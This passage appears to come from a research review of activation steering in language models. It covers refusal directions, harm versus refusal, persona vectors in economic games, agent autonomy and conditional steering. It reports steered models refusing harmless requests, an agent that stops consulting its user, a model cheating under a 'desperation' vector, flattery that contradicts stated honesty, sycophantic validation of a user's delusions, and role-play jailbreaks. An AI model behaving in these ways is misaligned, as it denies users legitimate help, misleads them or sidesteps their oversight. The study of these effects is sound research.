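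XSTest pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that have similar wording. If better examples were enough to make steering selective, the direction derived from XSTest should have had an advantage. At a strength of 30 it had none, giving 95% and 65%.

The strongest apparent evidence of selectivity is in the column for strength 10, but it depends on the baseline. Joad and colleagues built a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The unsteered model had refused 50 of each kind, so its refusal rate should be 50% for both. Taken at face value, the results show that weak steering in any of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse far more harmful requests than without steering, and only about half as many harmless ones (20–29%).

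It would be strange for steering toward refusal to halve refusals of harmless requests, so the improvement at strength 10 is hard to believe without a new unsteered run for the first experiment. The researchers report such a run for Llama-3-8B, with refusal rates of 44% and 26% rather than 50% and 50%. They report none for Gemma, so its real baseline may also have been different. However, weak steering with sparse-autoencoder features gave Gemma refusal rates of 54–69% for harmful requests and 44–52% for harmless ones, which fits a baseline near 50%.

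Llama gives a fairer test because its unsteered rates are known. Steering at a strength of 1 along the direction derived from requests for help with a crime raised refusals of harmful requests from 44% to 60% and of harmless ones from 26% to 31%. Discrimination (d′) rose from about 0.5 to 0.75, which is some evidence that the steering was selective. However, the set has only 100 requests of each kind, and refusals of harmful requests may have risen more because more of those requests were already close to the refusal threshold. The direction derived from incomplete requests did not improve discrimination, raising refusals by 2 points on harmful requests and 4 on harmless ones.

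Stronger steering removed what selectivity there was. At a strength of 2.5, the crime direction made Llama refuse every request in the set. At the strengths Joad and colleagues report, Llama either answered at least 40% of harmful requests or refused most harmless ones. They give no rates for strengths between 1 and 2.5, so a useful setting could lie in that range.

#### The excuse follows the direction

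Although the directions had similar effects on refusal rates, they produced different kinds of refusal. One model was steered along the direction derived from requests beyond its abilities. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied, "I can't steal money from an old lady. I'm just a text-based AI". The model was right to refuse, but its reason fit a request to commit the theft, whereas the user had asked for instructions.

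This direction led Gemma to cite its own limitations in all 25 harmful test cases. The direction from incomplete requests made it claim not to understand in 76% of its refusals. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen-7B. For example, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person mostly led both models to cite safety.

The examples behind each direction also differ in topic, which could have explained the excuses. To check this, Joad and colleagues rewrote the 32 requests behind a direction to change the reason for declining but keep the topic. Turning safety cases into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited those limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewritings toward safety had smaller effects, and two others had no clear effect. The directions therefore seem to partly represent the reason for refusing, not just the topic.

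### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

The eleven sets of examples differed in many ways at once. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, made a closer comparison using 213 groups of four matched requests. In one of their worked examples, all four ask how to find a phone number:

| Reason to decline | The model should decline | The model should answer |
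|---|---|---|
| It can't know | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| It would be unsafe | A named neighbour | The apartment building's management office |

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with versions they trained to refuse for both reasons. They kept only groups in which all six models refused the first two requests and answered the other two. They then computed one direction for each reason by contrasting the two columns.

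At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. To see what this means, take two directions of length 1 with a similarity of 0.75, and draw a line halfway between them. Each direction extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.75}{2}} \approx 0.94 \quad\text{along that line and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.75}{2}} \approx 0.35$$

at right angles to it. Refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety therefore have a large part in common, plus a smaller part of their own. The similarity is higher than for most of the pairs that Joad and colleagues compared, perhaps because matching the requests removed unrelated differences.

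A linear probe trained to separate unsafe requests from their harmless partners also separated unknowable requests from answerable ones, with 80–86% accuracy. A probe trained to separate unknowable requests from answerable ones was only 58–63% accurate at separating unsafe requests from harmless ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Son and colleagues conclude that the safety direction captures more of what the two types of refusal share.

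The steering test used only requests that the models should answer. Adding either direction generally increased refusals of both kinds of harmless request. The increase was largest in the trained version of Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. Because every model had answered these requests without steering, the new refusals were all errors. But the researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases like "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately", and the shared part of the directions promotes words such as "sorry", so some of the increase could come from answers that apologized but still helped.

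Son and colleagues also steered with only the part specific to each type of refusal. In the example they show, the part from ignorance made the model cite a lack of knowledge, and the part from safety made it cite safety concerns. They propose that a model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason in later layers. This fits the other two studies, in which the stated reason could change while the model still refused.

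Suppose an operator wants a medical assistant to say it doesn't know when a user asks about a drug that doesn't exist. A vector for admitting ignorance would also contain the shared part, a general push toward declining, so the assistant might stop answering questions about aspirin too.

### More than one dimension

Adding several directions at once might give better control if one is too crude. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) studies how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. It compares safety refusals with refusals in general contexts, such as a model declining to compare nuclear fission with fusion because its instructions say to refuse everything.

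To find directions for safety, they contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, as most earlier studies had done. To find directions for general refusal, they contrasted refusals with helpful responses to the same harmless question. They extracted one, two, three or five directions from each set of examples, using three statistical methods.

One direction was enough to control safety refusals, and adding more helped little. Even five directions did not reliably control refusal in general contexts, though most of the reported shortfall was in suppressing refusal rather than inducing it. In Llama, with one of the three methods, the benefit of extra directions largely levelled off after three.

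The result is therefore good evidence that the two kinds of refusal have different structures inside these models. It gives no reason to expect that more directions would make induced refusals fit the request better. With k directions and fixed strengths, the formula is

$$h' = h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k = h + u$$

where u is the sum of all the terms after h. Since u is the same for every request, steering with five directions amounts to adding a single vector. The extra directions give the researcher more vectors to choose from, but they don't let the push depend on the request unless the strengths do.

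Wang and colleagues steered the models on 50 harmless questions and counted any coherent refusal as a success, even a refusal to explain nuclear fusion or how to learn Spanish. Their test of induced refusal therefore couldn't have detected whether the models refused selectively.

### Saying no and judging a request harmful

All these vectors make a model more likely to decline, but a model can decline a request without judging it harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The directions differ partly in where researchers take the activations. *HARC* (2026), which builds on this work, computes the harm direction at the last token of the user's request and the refusal direction at a token between the request and the answer.

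Zhao and colleagues tested whether steering makes a model judge a request harmful or only pushes it toward declining. They followed a request with a question about whether it was harmful, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". A refusal might ordinarily begin with "No", but here "No" means that the request is harmless. A model with only a push toward declining should therefore answer "No", while one that judges the request harmful should answer "Certainly".

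Steering along the harm direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement. A reply to a comment on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post about the study, adds that without the two fixed options, a model steered toward refusal may ignore the question and decline to answer. That would again be literal transfer, since asking whether a request is harmful is itself harmless.

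The harm direction is more likely than the refusal direction to adapt to context, because what a model should do about harm depends on its task. For example, if a model has to label forum messages as threatening or not, steering along the harm direction could make it label more of them as threatening, as a more cautious moderator would, whereas steering along the refusal direction could make it fail at the task by declining to label them. A chat assistant that judged a request harmful could refuse, give a warning or suggest a safer alternative.

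However, this kind of adaptation concerns the form of the response, not whether it is warranted. The plain formula adds the same amount of apparent harm to requests for a bomb recipe and a soup recipe. If the steering is strong enough, the model may respond sensibly to a danger that isn't there. In signal detection terms, steering toward harm could lower the criterion for refusing without improving discrimination between harmful and harmless requests.

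Some evidence suggests that refusal steering also makes models refuse harmless requests. In tests on a small Qwen model under attack, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no setting at which adding a harm direction increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) found that plain refusal vectors also increased refusals indiscriminately, and it addresses this by checking the request before steering.

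When Gemma called language learning dangerous, steering may have changed its judgement about harm, or it may only have produced the usual wording of a safety refusal. The second explanation is possible because Khindkar and Povarova chose their features using activations from just before the response, where other researchers look for the refusal direction. They could test which explanation is right by asking the steered model whether learning Spanish is harmful, with "Certainly" and "No" as the options.

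## Whether steering changes actions or only wording

Asking a language model about its character takes much less work than watching what it does, so many studies of personality rely on questionnaires. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers predict behaviour. They gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and on self-regulation, then set them tasks adapted from psychology. To test for sycophancy, for example, they had a model answer a moral dilemma with no agreed solution, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion. They counted the model as sycophantic if it switched to the user's side.

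Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the largest models did better, but only Qwen3 235B, which matched the human direction 82% of the time, was clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues also prompted the models to adopt a persona, then tested how well each score predicted whether the persona was present. For an agreeable persona, the coefficient was between 3.6 and 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness, but between −0.05 and 0.32 for sycophancy. A coefficient of zero means the score doesn't help predict the persona. A self-regulated persona similarly changed what models reported about their self-control without reliably changing the risks they took in a card game.

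Some of this gap may come from the choice of tasks, since an agreeable person can still hold firm on a moral question. Questionnaires are also an imperfect guide to how people behave. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which self-reports and behavioural tests of the same trait correlated at only about 0 to 0.2.

Steering allows a tighter comparison, because a researcher can add the same vector while the model fills in a questionnaire and while it plays a game. Kocielnik and colleagues did this for risk-taking. Their vectors from descriptions of people clearly changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but did not reliably change play in the card and balloon games. Vectors from the model's own choices changed play but had little effect on self-reports.

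Steering vectors from instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible" affected both actions and wording. But removing surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, left only 32% of the effect on play.

The researchers then added a vector that changes how the model gambles to one that changes its self-reports. When they reversed the sign of the self-report vector, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. A steered model can therefore describe itself as more careful while gambling more, so a questionnaire can't show that a caution vector has made an agent cautious.

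### Altruism and forgiveness in economic games

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, measured generosity in dollars as well as in words. They built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B from 50 moral dilemmas about matters like charitable giving and helping coworkers, then had the model play six games against a second player:

- **Dictator Game:** the model gives away any part of $100, and the other player has no say.
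- **Ultimatum Game:** the model proposes a split of $100, and both players get nothing if the other one refuses.
- **Trust Game:** the model sends any part of $100, the game triples that amount, and the other player decides how much to return.
- **Apology Game:** the model has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation.
- **Overfishing:** both players take fish from a lake, and the stock collapses if they take more than 100 in total.
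- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** both players decide at the same time whether to cooperate.

Steering changed both the model's choices and its wording. At a steering strength of 3, its average gift in the Dictator Game rose from $15 to $55, and the word "kind", which had almost never appeared, appeared about once per answer. Its offers in the Ultimatum and Apology games also rose, and it cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

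Steering affected the model's wording and its offers differently. In the Apology Game, a judge model's rating of the answers' altruism tripled as steering strength rose from 0 to 5, while the amount offered rose by only half. Steering strongly away from altruism made the model offer more in the Dictator and Ultimatum games, but the ratings did not clearly show this reversal.

#### A forgiving tone and a smaller transfer

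The gap was wider for forgiveness. In one version of the Trust Game, the prompt said that the other player had returned nothing last time. If the model sends x dollars and gets y back, the payoffs are

$$\text{model: } 100 - x + y, \qquad \text{other player: } 3x - y$$

When strongly steered toward forgiveness, the model talked about "rebuilding confidence" but sent around $30, less than it sent without steering. The table compares this with sending $60, an amount chosen for illustration.

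| Amount sent | Payoffs if the other player returns half | Payoffs if the other player returns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | Model $115, other player $45 | Model $70, other player $90 |
| $60 | Model $130, other player $90 | Model $40, other player $180 |

Sending $30 limits the loss if the other player betrays again, but leaves both players worse off if that player has reformed. The judge model rated the steered answers as more forgiving even though the steered model sent the other player less money.

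The description that Sun and Zhang used to build the vector included being willing to restore trust, so by that standard a smaller transfer is less forgiving. It might otherwise seem reasonable, since people can forgive a friend and still lend them less.

The result of another of their games is harder to defend in this way. Each player receives $25, and the other player then takes an extra $15. The model can pay $5 to make the other player lose $15, which changes the payoffs from $25 and $40 to $20 and $25. Punishing brings the model no gain or protection, but its choices again became less forgiving as steering toward forgiveness increased.

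This may be because talking about forgiveness draws attention to the wrong that needs forgiving. In the Trust Game, the unsteered model's responses mostly expressed sympathy for the other player's difficulties and discussed what the model could gain. The evidence comes from one small model, and a single judge model selected the training examples, rated the answers and extracted the choices.

#### Kindness, optimism or fairness

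A model might send more money in the Trust Game out of kindness or out of optimism about what it will get back, and the amount sent doesn't show which. If it expects to get back half of the tripled sum, it expects to gain 50 cents on every dollar it sends. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for expecting altruism or forgiveness from others, and had the model predict what the other player would do. These vectors changed its predictions more than the vectors for its own altruism and forgiveness did. Kindness and optimism are therefore at least partly separate inside the model, and a researcher should check which one a vector changes.

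Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, provide stronger evidence that steering can change a choice directly. They read Llama-3.1-8B's choices from its next-word probabilities, so the model wrote no justification that could have influenced its choices. Their steering vector came from Dictator Game prompts that differed only in calling the model "generous" or "selfish". In the Trust Game, adding this vector raised the average investment from 16.4% of the model's money to 43.2%, and reversing the vector lowered the investment to 2.8%.

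The vector barely changed answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it doesn't seem to promote larger numbers in general. But each puzzle has a right answer, which may have made the model's answers harder to change than its choices in a game where any amount is allowed.

It is also unclear whether the vector represents generosity. In the Ultimatum Game, it raised the model's offers, but it also raised the smallest offer the model would accept. A generous player would accept less and let the other player keep more. A preference for equal splits explains both changes better, and some of the features that make up the vector promote words like "split" and "equal".

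### Five agent traits and one tendency

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as it worked through office-style tasks. The model could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Yap built vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference, then ran each of 50 scenarios once without steering and once under each of 35 steering conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs.

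Without steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user. The autonomy vector at a strength of 2 cut questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per run and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. This is a large change in the agent's actions, but the other four vectors also made it less likely to ask questions. The table gives effects at a strength of 2 as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. An effect of 0.8 is usually considered large.

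| Vector | Effect on the score for its own trait | Effect on working without asking the user |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 |
| Risk-taking | 0.40 | 1.29 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 |

Even the deference vector made the agent defer less, by Yap's measure. Questions per run fell to 0.58, 0.38 and zero at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. At strength 2, the agent also made more of the other tool calls, and at 3 it made no tool calls at all. If the vector had only been too weak, the agent would have behaved much as before, and a higher strength might have helped. Raising the strength reduced the questions further, so the problem lies in what the vector represents in the model.

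The name "deference" may be part of the problem. Yap defined deference as following instructions literally, avoiding challenges and holding back suggestions, but scored it by whether the agent asked the user anything. An agent that follows instructions without questioning them might well ask less. The vector could therefore produce deference as Yap defined it but not as Yap scored it, and so would not help an operator who wanted an agent that checks before acting.

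Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly move one tendency, to act independently rather than defer to the user. The scoring makes this pattern look clearer than it is, because a run with no tool calls counts as autonomous. The persistence and risk-taking vectors had the largest effects on autonomy, but they mostly stopped the agent from asking questions without getting it to do anything else, so their results look more like breakdown than independence. The tool-use and deference vectors are better evidence for a shared tendency, because they increased other tool calls while reducing questions.

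The vectors also differed in some of their effects. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector at a strength of 3, 88% were web searches. The five vectors were nearly orthogonal, with no cosine similarity above 0.09, so Yap did not find the same direction five times. However, most of them came from different layers, which makes their directions hard to compare. As with the Big Five vectors, separate directions led to overlapping behaviour.

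The scores also don't record whether the agent should have asked. An agent told to clear out old files should check which ones, while an agent told to find the population of Lisbon can look it up. If steering reduces questions equally in both cases, it has made the agent more willing to act without asking but hasn't improved its judgement about when to do so.

### The same choice for a different reason

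A vector can also produce the intended choice for a reason that has little to do with the trait. Liu and colleagues wrote 3,200 scenarios, each with two sensible options that differ in one pattern of behaviour, such as how organised or risky they are. They paired each option with a short rationale explaining its appeal and a final answer, then built one kind of vector from activations on the rationales and another from activations on the answers.

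In one scenario, six bags of groceries are mixed up in the kitchen. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B chose the more organised option. Both kinds of vector, applied at the same layer and strength, made it leave the groceries in their bags, but the reasons in its output differed. With the reason-based vector, its output said this felt "more spontaneous and flexible", while with the answer-based vector it said it was "not really in the mood to unpack everything right now".

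Across 20 patterns of behaviour, the reason-based and answer-based vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37. When Liu and colleagues broke down the vectors for organisation with a sparse autoencoder, the reason-based one aligned with a feature for improvising and the answer-based one with a feature for not caring. The researchers had designed the less organised option to be a competent way of working, so indifference was not the trait they wanted.

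The model can also contradict its own stated intention, which is a worse mismatch than a poor excuse. In a scenario about sincerity, the answer-based vector led the model to say that it would give a professor honest feedback, then to write "You're a genius".

#### How much a choice reveals

The reason-based vectors transferred very well when judged by choices alone. Liu and colleagues built them from scenarios in which the model decides for itself, then tested them in scenarios where it gives advice or carries out a task. Across seven models, switching from negative to positive steering changed the share of choices for the targeted option by 80 percentage points in the original setting, 72 to 74 points for advice, and 67 points for tasks.

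However, vectors for the wrong trait could also change choices. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector tested on its own trait moved choices by 78 points on average. Vectors for unrelated traits, nearly orthogonal to the correct one, still moved them by 43, while random vectors of the same size moved them by only 9. For example, on a question about scattered recipes, a sensation-seeking vector led to the same choice as the vector for being less organised, because the model treated the search as a treasure hunt. A high rate of intended choices is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the intended trait.

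The model's stated reasons also call for caution, because in the published examples it names its choice before explaining it, so the explanation may be made up afterwards. The reason-based vectors also come from text about why an option is appealing, so they probably promote that kind of language, and some of their apparent advantage could be literal transfer of wording. The comparison clearly shows that the two kinds of vector make the model give different reasons, but it doesn't show that either reason caused the choice.

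### Different strengths for words and decisions

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (Glover, 2026), a small study of Gemma 3 1B, found that changing a decision took four times the steering strength needed to change a description. At a strength of 0.05, a fear vector made the man in a story about a dark forest uneasy, and he looked for a way out. But when the model had to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had come to harm, and a safe red one, the vector had no effect on its choice until the strength reached about 0.20.

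Glover then compared four conditions at this higher strength, with 40 usable answers in each. The vector represented the emotion of an earlier experience, and in two conditions the prompt also described that experience. The table shows how often the model chose the safe path.

| | No vector | Emotion vector |
|---|---|---|
| No description of past events | 20% | 22% |
| Description of past events | 52% | 80% |

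Without the description, the vector shifted the log-odds of the model's choices by only about 0.1, presumably because a general signal of danger doesn't identify the dangerous path. With the description, the shift was about 1.3. The two shifts would be equal if the vector had the same effect in every context, so the result hints that its effect depends on the information available to the model. But with 40 answers per condition, the difference between the shifts could easily be due to chance.

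The fourfold gap probably won't hold for other models. This one strongly preferred blue and whichever path came first, and steering had to overcome both preferences. A description is easier to affect because changing a few words can alter its mood, while a choice between two paths stays the same until steering outweighs the preference. The steering strength that changed decisions, 0.20, also damaged the text, with about half of the responses drifting into unrelated stories.

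A researcher who tunes a steering vector by its effect on tone could stop at a strength that changes the wording but not the decisions. The researcher could also miss a change in decisions that doesn't show in the tone. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cheated in calm prose when steered toward desperation. To catch both errors, the researcher has to measure wording and decisions separately at each strength.

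### What a test should record

Models' self-reports often diverge from their behaviour, so *PERSONA* (2026) rewrote the items of a Big Five questionnaire as scenarios and had a judge model rate the responses. This is an improvement on a plain questionnaire, but tone can still sway a judge, as the forgiveness ratings show.

Suppose an operator steers an office agent toward generosity, and a researcher records how much the agent gives away in the Dictator Game, the reason it states, and how much it pays on an $80 invoice, where generosity is irrelevant.

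| Vector | Gift out of $100 | Stated reason | Payment on the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 | Nobody can object | $80 |
| A | $50 | The other player has nothing | $80 |
| B | $15 | The other player has nothing | $80 |
| C | $50 | Working out a better split is too much trouble | $80 |
| D | $50 | The other player has nothing | $100 |

Only vector A makes the agent generous in a way that fits the context. A judge who reads only the reasons would also approve B, which changes only the wording, and D, which makes the agent overpay. Counting the gifts would rule out B but not C or D, and only checking the invoice would rule out D. Where possible, a program should read the amounts directly, and the judge should rate the reasons without seeing the amounts, so that a kind tone can't make up for a small gift.

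An agent may come up with its stated reason after the fact, so the researcher should also test whether that reason predicts what the agent does next. Vector C's agent says it splits the money evenly to save effort. If the researcher changes the game so that keeping all $100 takes no effort and sharing requires filling in a form, an agent that wants to save effort should keep the money, while one that cares about the other player should fill in the form.

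## Steering that depends on the input

The plain formula gives every request the same push, whereas conditional steering lets the push depend on the current activations. If one token gets a strength of α₁ and another gets α₂, the difference between them becomes

$$(h_1 + \alpha_1 v) - (h_2 + \alpha_2 v) = (h_1 - h_2) + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)v$$

In the earlier two-number example, the tokens at (2, 5) and (−4, 0) stayed (6, 5) apart after steering with v = (3, −1). If a method steers only the first token, at a strength of 2, they are (12, 3) apart. Conditional steering can therefore make two requests easier to tell apart at the steered layer, but whether it separates the right requests depends on how the method sets the steering for each input.

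### Thresholds for each token

The simplest designs only turn steering on or off. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* adds a vector of fixed strength only when the input meets a condition. The target and mirror steering that Herbster and colleagues used for honesty turns on or off separately for each token.

Both of their rules rely on a classifier that separates honest training responses from dishonest ones. It supplies a direction v̂ of length 1 and a boundary m along that direction. If a token's position along the direction, ρ, is at or above m, steering leaves the token alone. If ρ is below m, the rules are

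$$\text{target: } h' = h + (\mu^+ + \alpha\sigma^+ - \rho)\,\hat{v}, \qquad \text{mirror: } h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat{v}$$

where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest responses' positions. Target steering moves every dishonest-looking token to the same place. Mirror steering with α = 1 reflects the token across the boundary, and a higher α sends it further.

Suppose the boundary is at 2 and the honest responses have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. With α = 2, the target is at 7. The table shows where three tokens end up and where a plain push of 5 would put them.

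| Position before | Plain push of 5 | Target, α = 2 | Mirror, α = 1 | Mirror, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 6.9 | 7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| −2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 30 |

Target steering moves a token at 1.9 by 5.1 but doesn't move one at 2.1, so a small error in the boundary can have a large effect. Mirror steering barely moves tokens near the boundary. For honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, Herbster and colleagues set α to 36 for target steering and 4 for mirror steering. An α of 36 puts the target 36 standard deviations past the honest average. That standard deviation, σ⁺, is computed from averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens do, so the target is less extreme for a single token than the number suggests.

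#### Effects on general ability

A threshold should protect the model's general ability by leaving unrelated text alone. The table shows Llama's MMLU scores at the strengths the researchers selected.

| Method | Steering for honesty | Steering for compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Plain formula | about 69 | about 75 |
| Target | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 78.9 | 82.1 |

Mirror steering did well for both traits, but target steering for honesty did more damage than the plain formula. Herbster and colleagues' explanation is that, in Llama, tokens from ordinary prompts lay around or below the honesty boundary, so target steering moved exam questions a long way, as if they were dishonest. Mirror steering probably did less harm because its push is small near the boundary. In Qwen3.6-27B, target steering for honesty changed the MMLU score by no more than about 0.6 points.

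The classifier had learned only from honest and dishonest accounts of a model's own failures, so its training didn't determine which side of the boundary an exam question should fall on. A researcher could add neutral text to the training data, or lower the boundary until most neutral tokens lie above it, though this would also let more dishonest tokens through.

Threshold rules had a clearer advantage when Herbster and colleagues steered Llama away from toxicity, a trait they had not used to develop the methods. A judge compared the steered and unsteered models' answers to general requests, so a 50% win rate for the steered model means no loss of quality. Target steering won 44–51% of comparisons at all strengths tested, and mirror steering won 49–53%. The plain formula won 37% at a strength of 1 and 6% at 3, the strength the researchers had selected for reducing toxicity. They measured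 win rates and toxicity at different layers, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

### Keeping activations in a normal range

Lu and colleagues use a gentler kind of threshold to stop models drifting away from the Assistant persona. They set a floor τ on a token's position along the Assistant Axis:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - \rho)\,\hat{v}$$

With a floor of 5, a token at 7 stays where it is, one at 4.9 moves up by 0.1, and one at 1 moves up by 4. This is like target steering with the boundary and the target at the same value, so there is no jump at the boundary.

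To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues looked at 912,000 responses that their models had given as the Assistant and in other roles. Setting the floor at the 25th percentile of positions along the axis gave the best balance of safety and ability. To get a useful effect, they had to apply it at several layers at once, using 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

The floor cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. However, the researchers chose the layers and the floor using results from these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

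They also replayed several conversations, keeping the user messages the same. In one, a user became convinced they were uncovering a theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Unsteered Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the floor in place, it hedged its claims and encouraged healthier behaviour.

A floor suits this problem because an operator usually wants the same persona throughout a conversation. It suits fiction less well, because a model asked for a story told by a ghost should move away from the Assistant, and the floor would push it back toward a consultant's manner. With the floor, Qwen still played an information broker who helps with insider trading, but it refused unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives. That is a good sign, but none of the four benchmarks measures how well a model plays a character.

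### Varying the strength

A method can also compute a different strength for each token. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction fixed at each layer and learn a formula for the strength:

$$\alpha(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

For example, if w = (0.5, 0) and b = −1, the steering strength is 2 for an activation of (6, 2), 0 for (2, 5), and −1 for (0, 4). The negative strength pushes the last activation away from the behaviour. The researchers learned w and b by training the model to reproduce ten example answers per task, with everything else frozen.

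They tested the method on 11 tasks and four models. Average accuracy rose from 65.1% with a fixed strength to 86.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74.4% to 88.0% in Llama-3.1-70B. Tasks such as step-by-step maths and translation improved by 20 to 35 points, while positive tone improved by only 1.5 points and ornate vocabulary got slightly worse. A fixed strength is evidently good enough when every sentence needs the same change.

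In the most direct demonstration of sensitivity to context, Llama-3.1-8B filled in a form with several fields. Steering made one field more positive and another more negative, while a third remained an exact copy of the original text. A single fixed strength can't do this, because the two changes need strengths of opposite sign.

However, the learned strengths do much of the work themselves. With a random direction in place of a meaningful one, Qwen's accuracy was still 72.4%, compared with 32.0% for a random direction at a fixed strength. The formula for steering can be rewritten as

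$$h' = h + (w \cdot h + b)\,v = (I + v w^{\top})h + b\,v$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. The method therefore amounts to a small trained change to the network, and its success on a task is weak evidence that v represents the intended trait.

All ten example answers also showed the wanted behaviour, so the formula had no examples of when to steer less. Hsu and colleagues checked for side effects by steering a model toward one task and testing it on all 11. When they steered toward refusing or complying with harmful requests, the learned strengths were competitive with a fixed strength at preserving behaviour on the other tasks, but not clearly better. Their much higher success rate on the target task did not come with a comparable gain in selectivity.

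### Varying the direction

One direction may not suit every input. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the activations of truthful and false examples into clusters, then pairs each false cluster with a truthful one so that the directions from false to truthful are as similar as possible. Suppose the false clusters are centred at (0, 0) and (0, 10), and the truthful ones at (4, 1) and (4, 9). Pairing neighbours gives directions of (4, 1) and (4, −1), which are more similar than the (4, 9) and (4, −9) from the other pairing, so the method keeps the first pairing. At each step, it uses the direction that fits the current activation. A token whose activation is (1, 9) is closest to the cluster at (0, 10), so it gets (4, −1).

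The researchers tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that answers "I have no comment" to everything is truthful but useless. One version of the method raised this score by an average of 34% over six unsteered models, compared with 17% for the best method that steers every input the same way.

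Wang and colleagues argue that steering with a single direction pushes models into refusing, but their results for Llama 2 7B only partly support this. With a single direction, uninformative answers rose from 37% to 45%, while outright refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6%. The lowest refusal rate among the versions of their method was 8.1%, compared with 7.6% for a competing method that applies the same operation to every input, so reducing refusals doesn't require choosing a direction for each input.

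In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) vary the direction without clusters. They train small changes to the matrices that determine which tokens attention reads and what it passes on. These changes stay fixed after training, but their effect on an activation depends on the surrounding text. They train one set of changes per model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers for many concepts, then use it on new concepts.

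They compared the resulting shifts in activations with ordinary steering vectors for 150 concepts. A single vector matched the shifts well for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, but less well for the framing of an argument. This fits the earlier finding that language vectors transfer widely. But an effect can vary with context without being appropriate to it. The method could also weaken refusals when the steering concept was harmful.

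### Letting the model choose a mix of traits

*PERSONA* uses the model itself to set the steering for each situation. Before each reply, the model takes in a description of its character and the user's message, then outputs a number from −2 to 2 for each of the Big Five traits. The method drops numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, multiplies each remaining trait's vector by its number, and adds the results. If the model output −1.5 for conscientiousness, 1 for neuroticism and 0.3 for openness, the combined steering vector would be −1.5 times the conscientiousness vector plus the neuroticism vector.

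On MMLU, the model chose numbers close to zero, and scores changed by at most one percentage point. On TruthfulQA, it raised the trait "dependable", and scores rose slightly or stayed the same. In role-play dialogues, a judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. For instance, when an invitation arrived during a rush, a steered food-truck owner sounded appropriately overwhelmed, while the unsteered one calmly laid out a plan.

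This design is better able than a threshold to detect that a surprise party calls for discretion, because the model can reason about the whole situation. But the study compares it only with an unsteered model, which didn't get the extra step of thinking about personality. A fairer control would put the chosen traits into the prompt as words. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from the model's judgement and not from the vectors.

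### Steering by predicted behaviour

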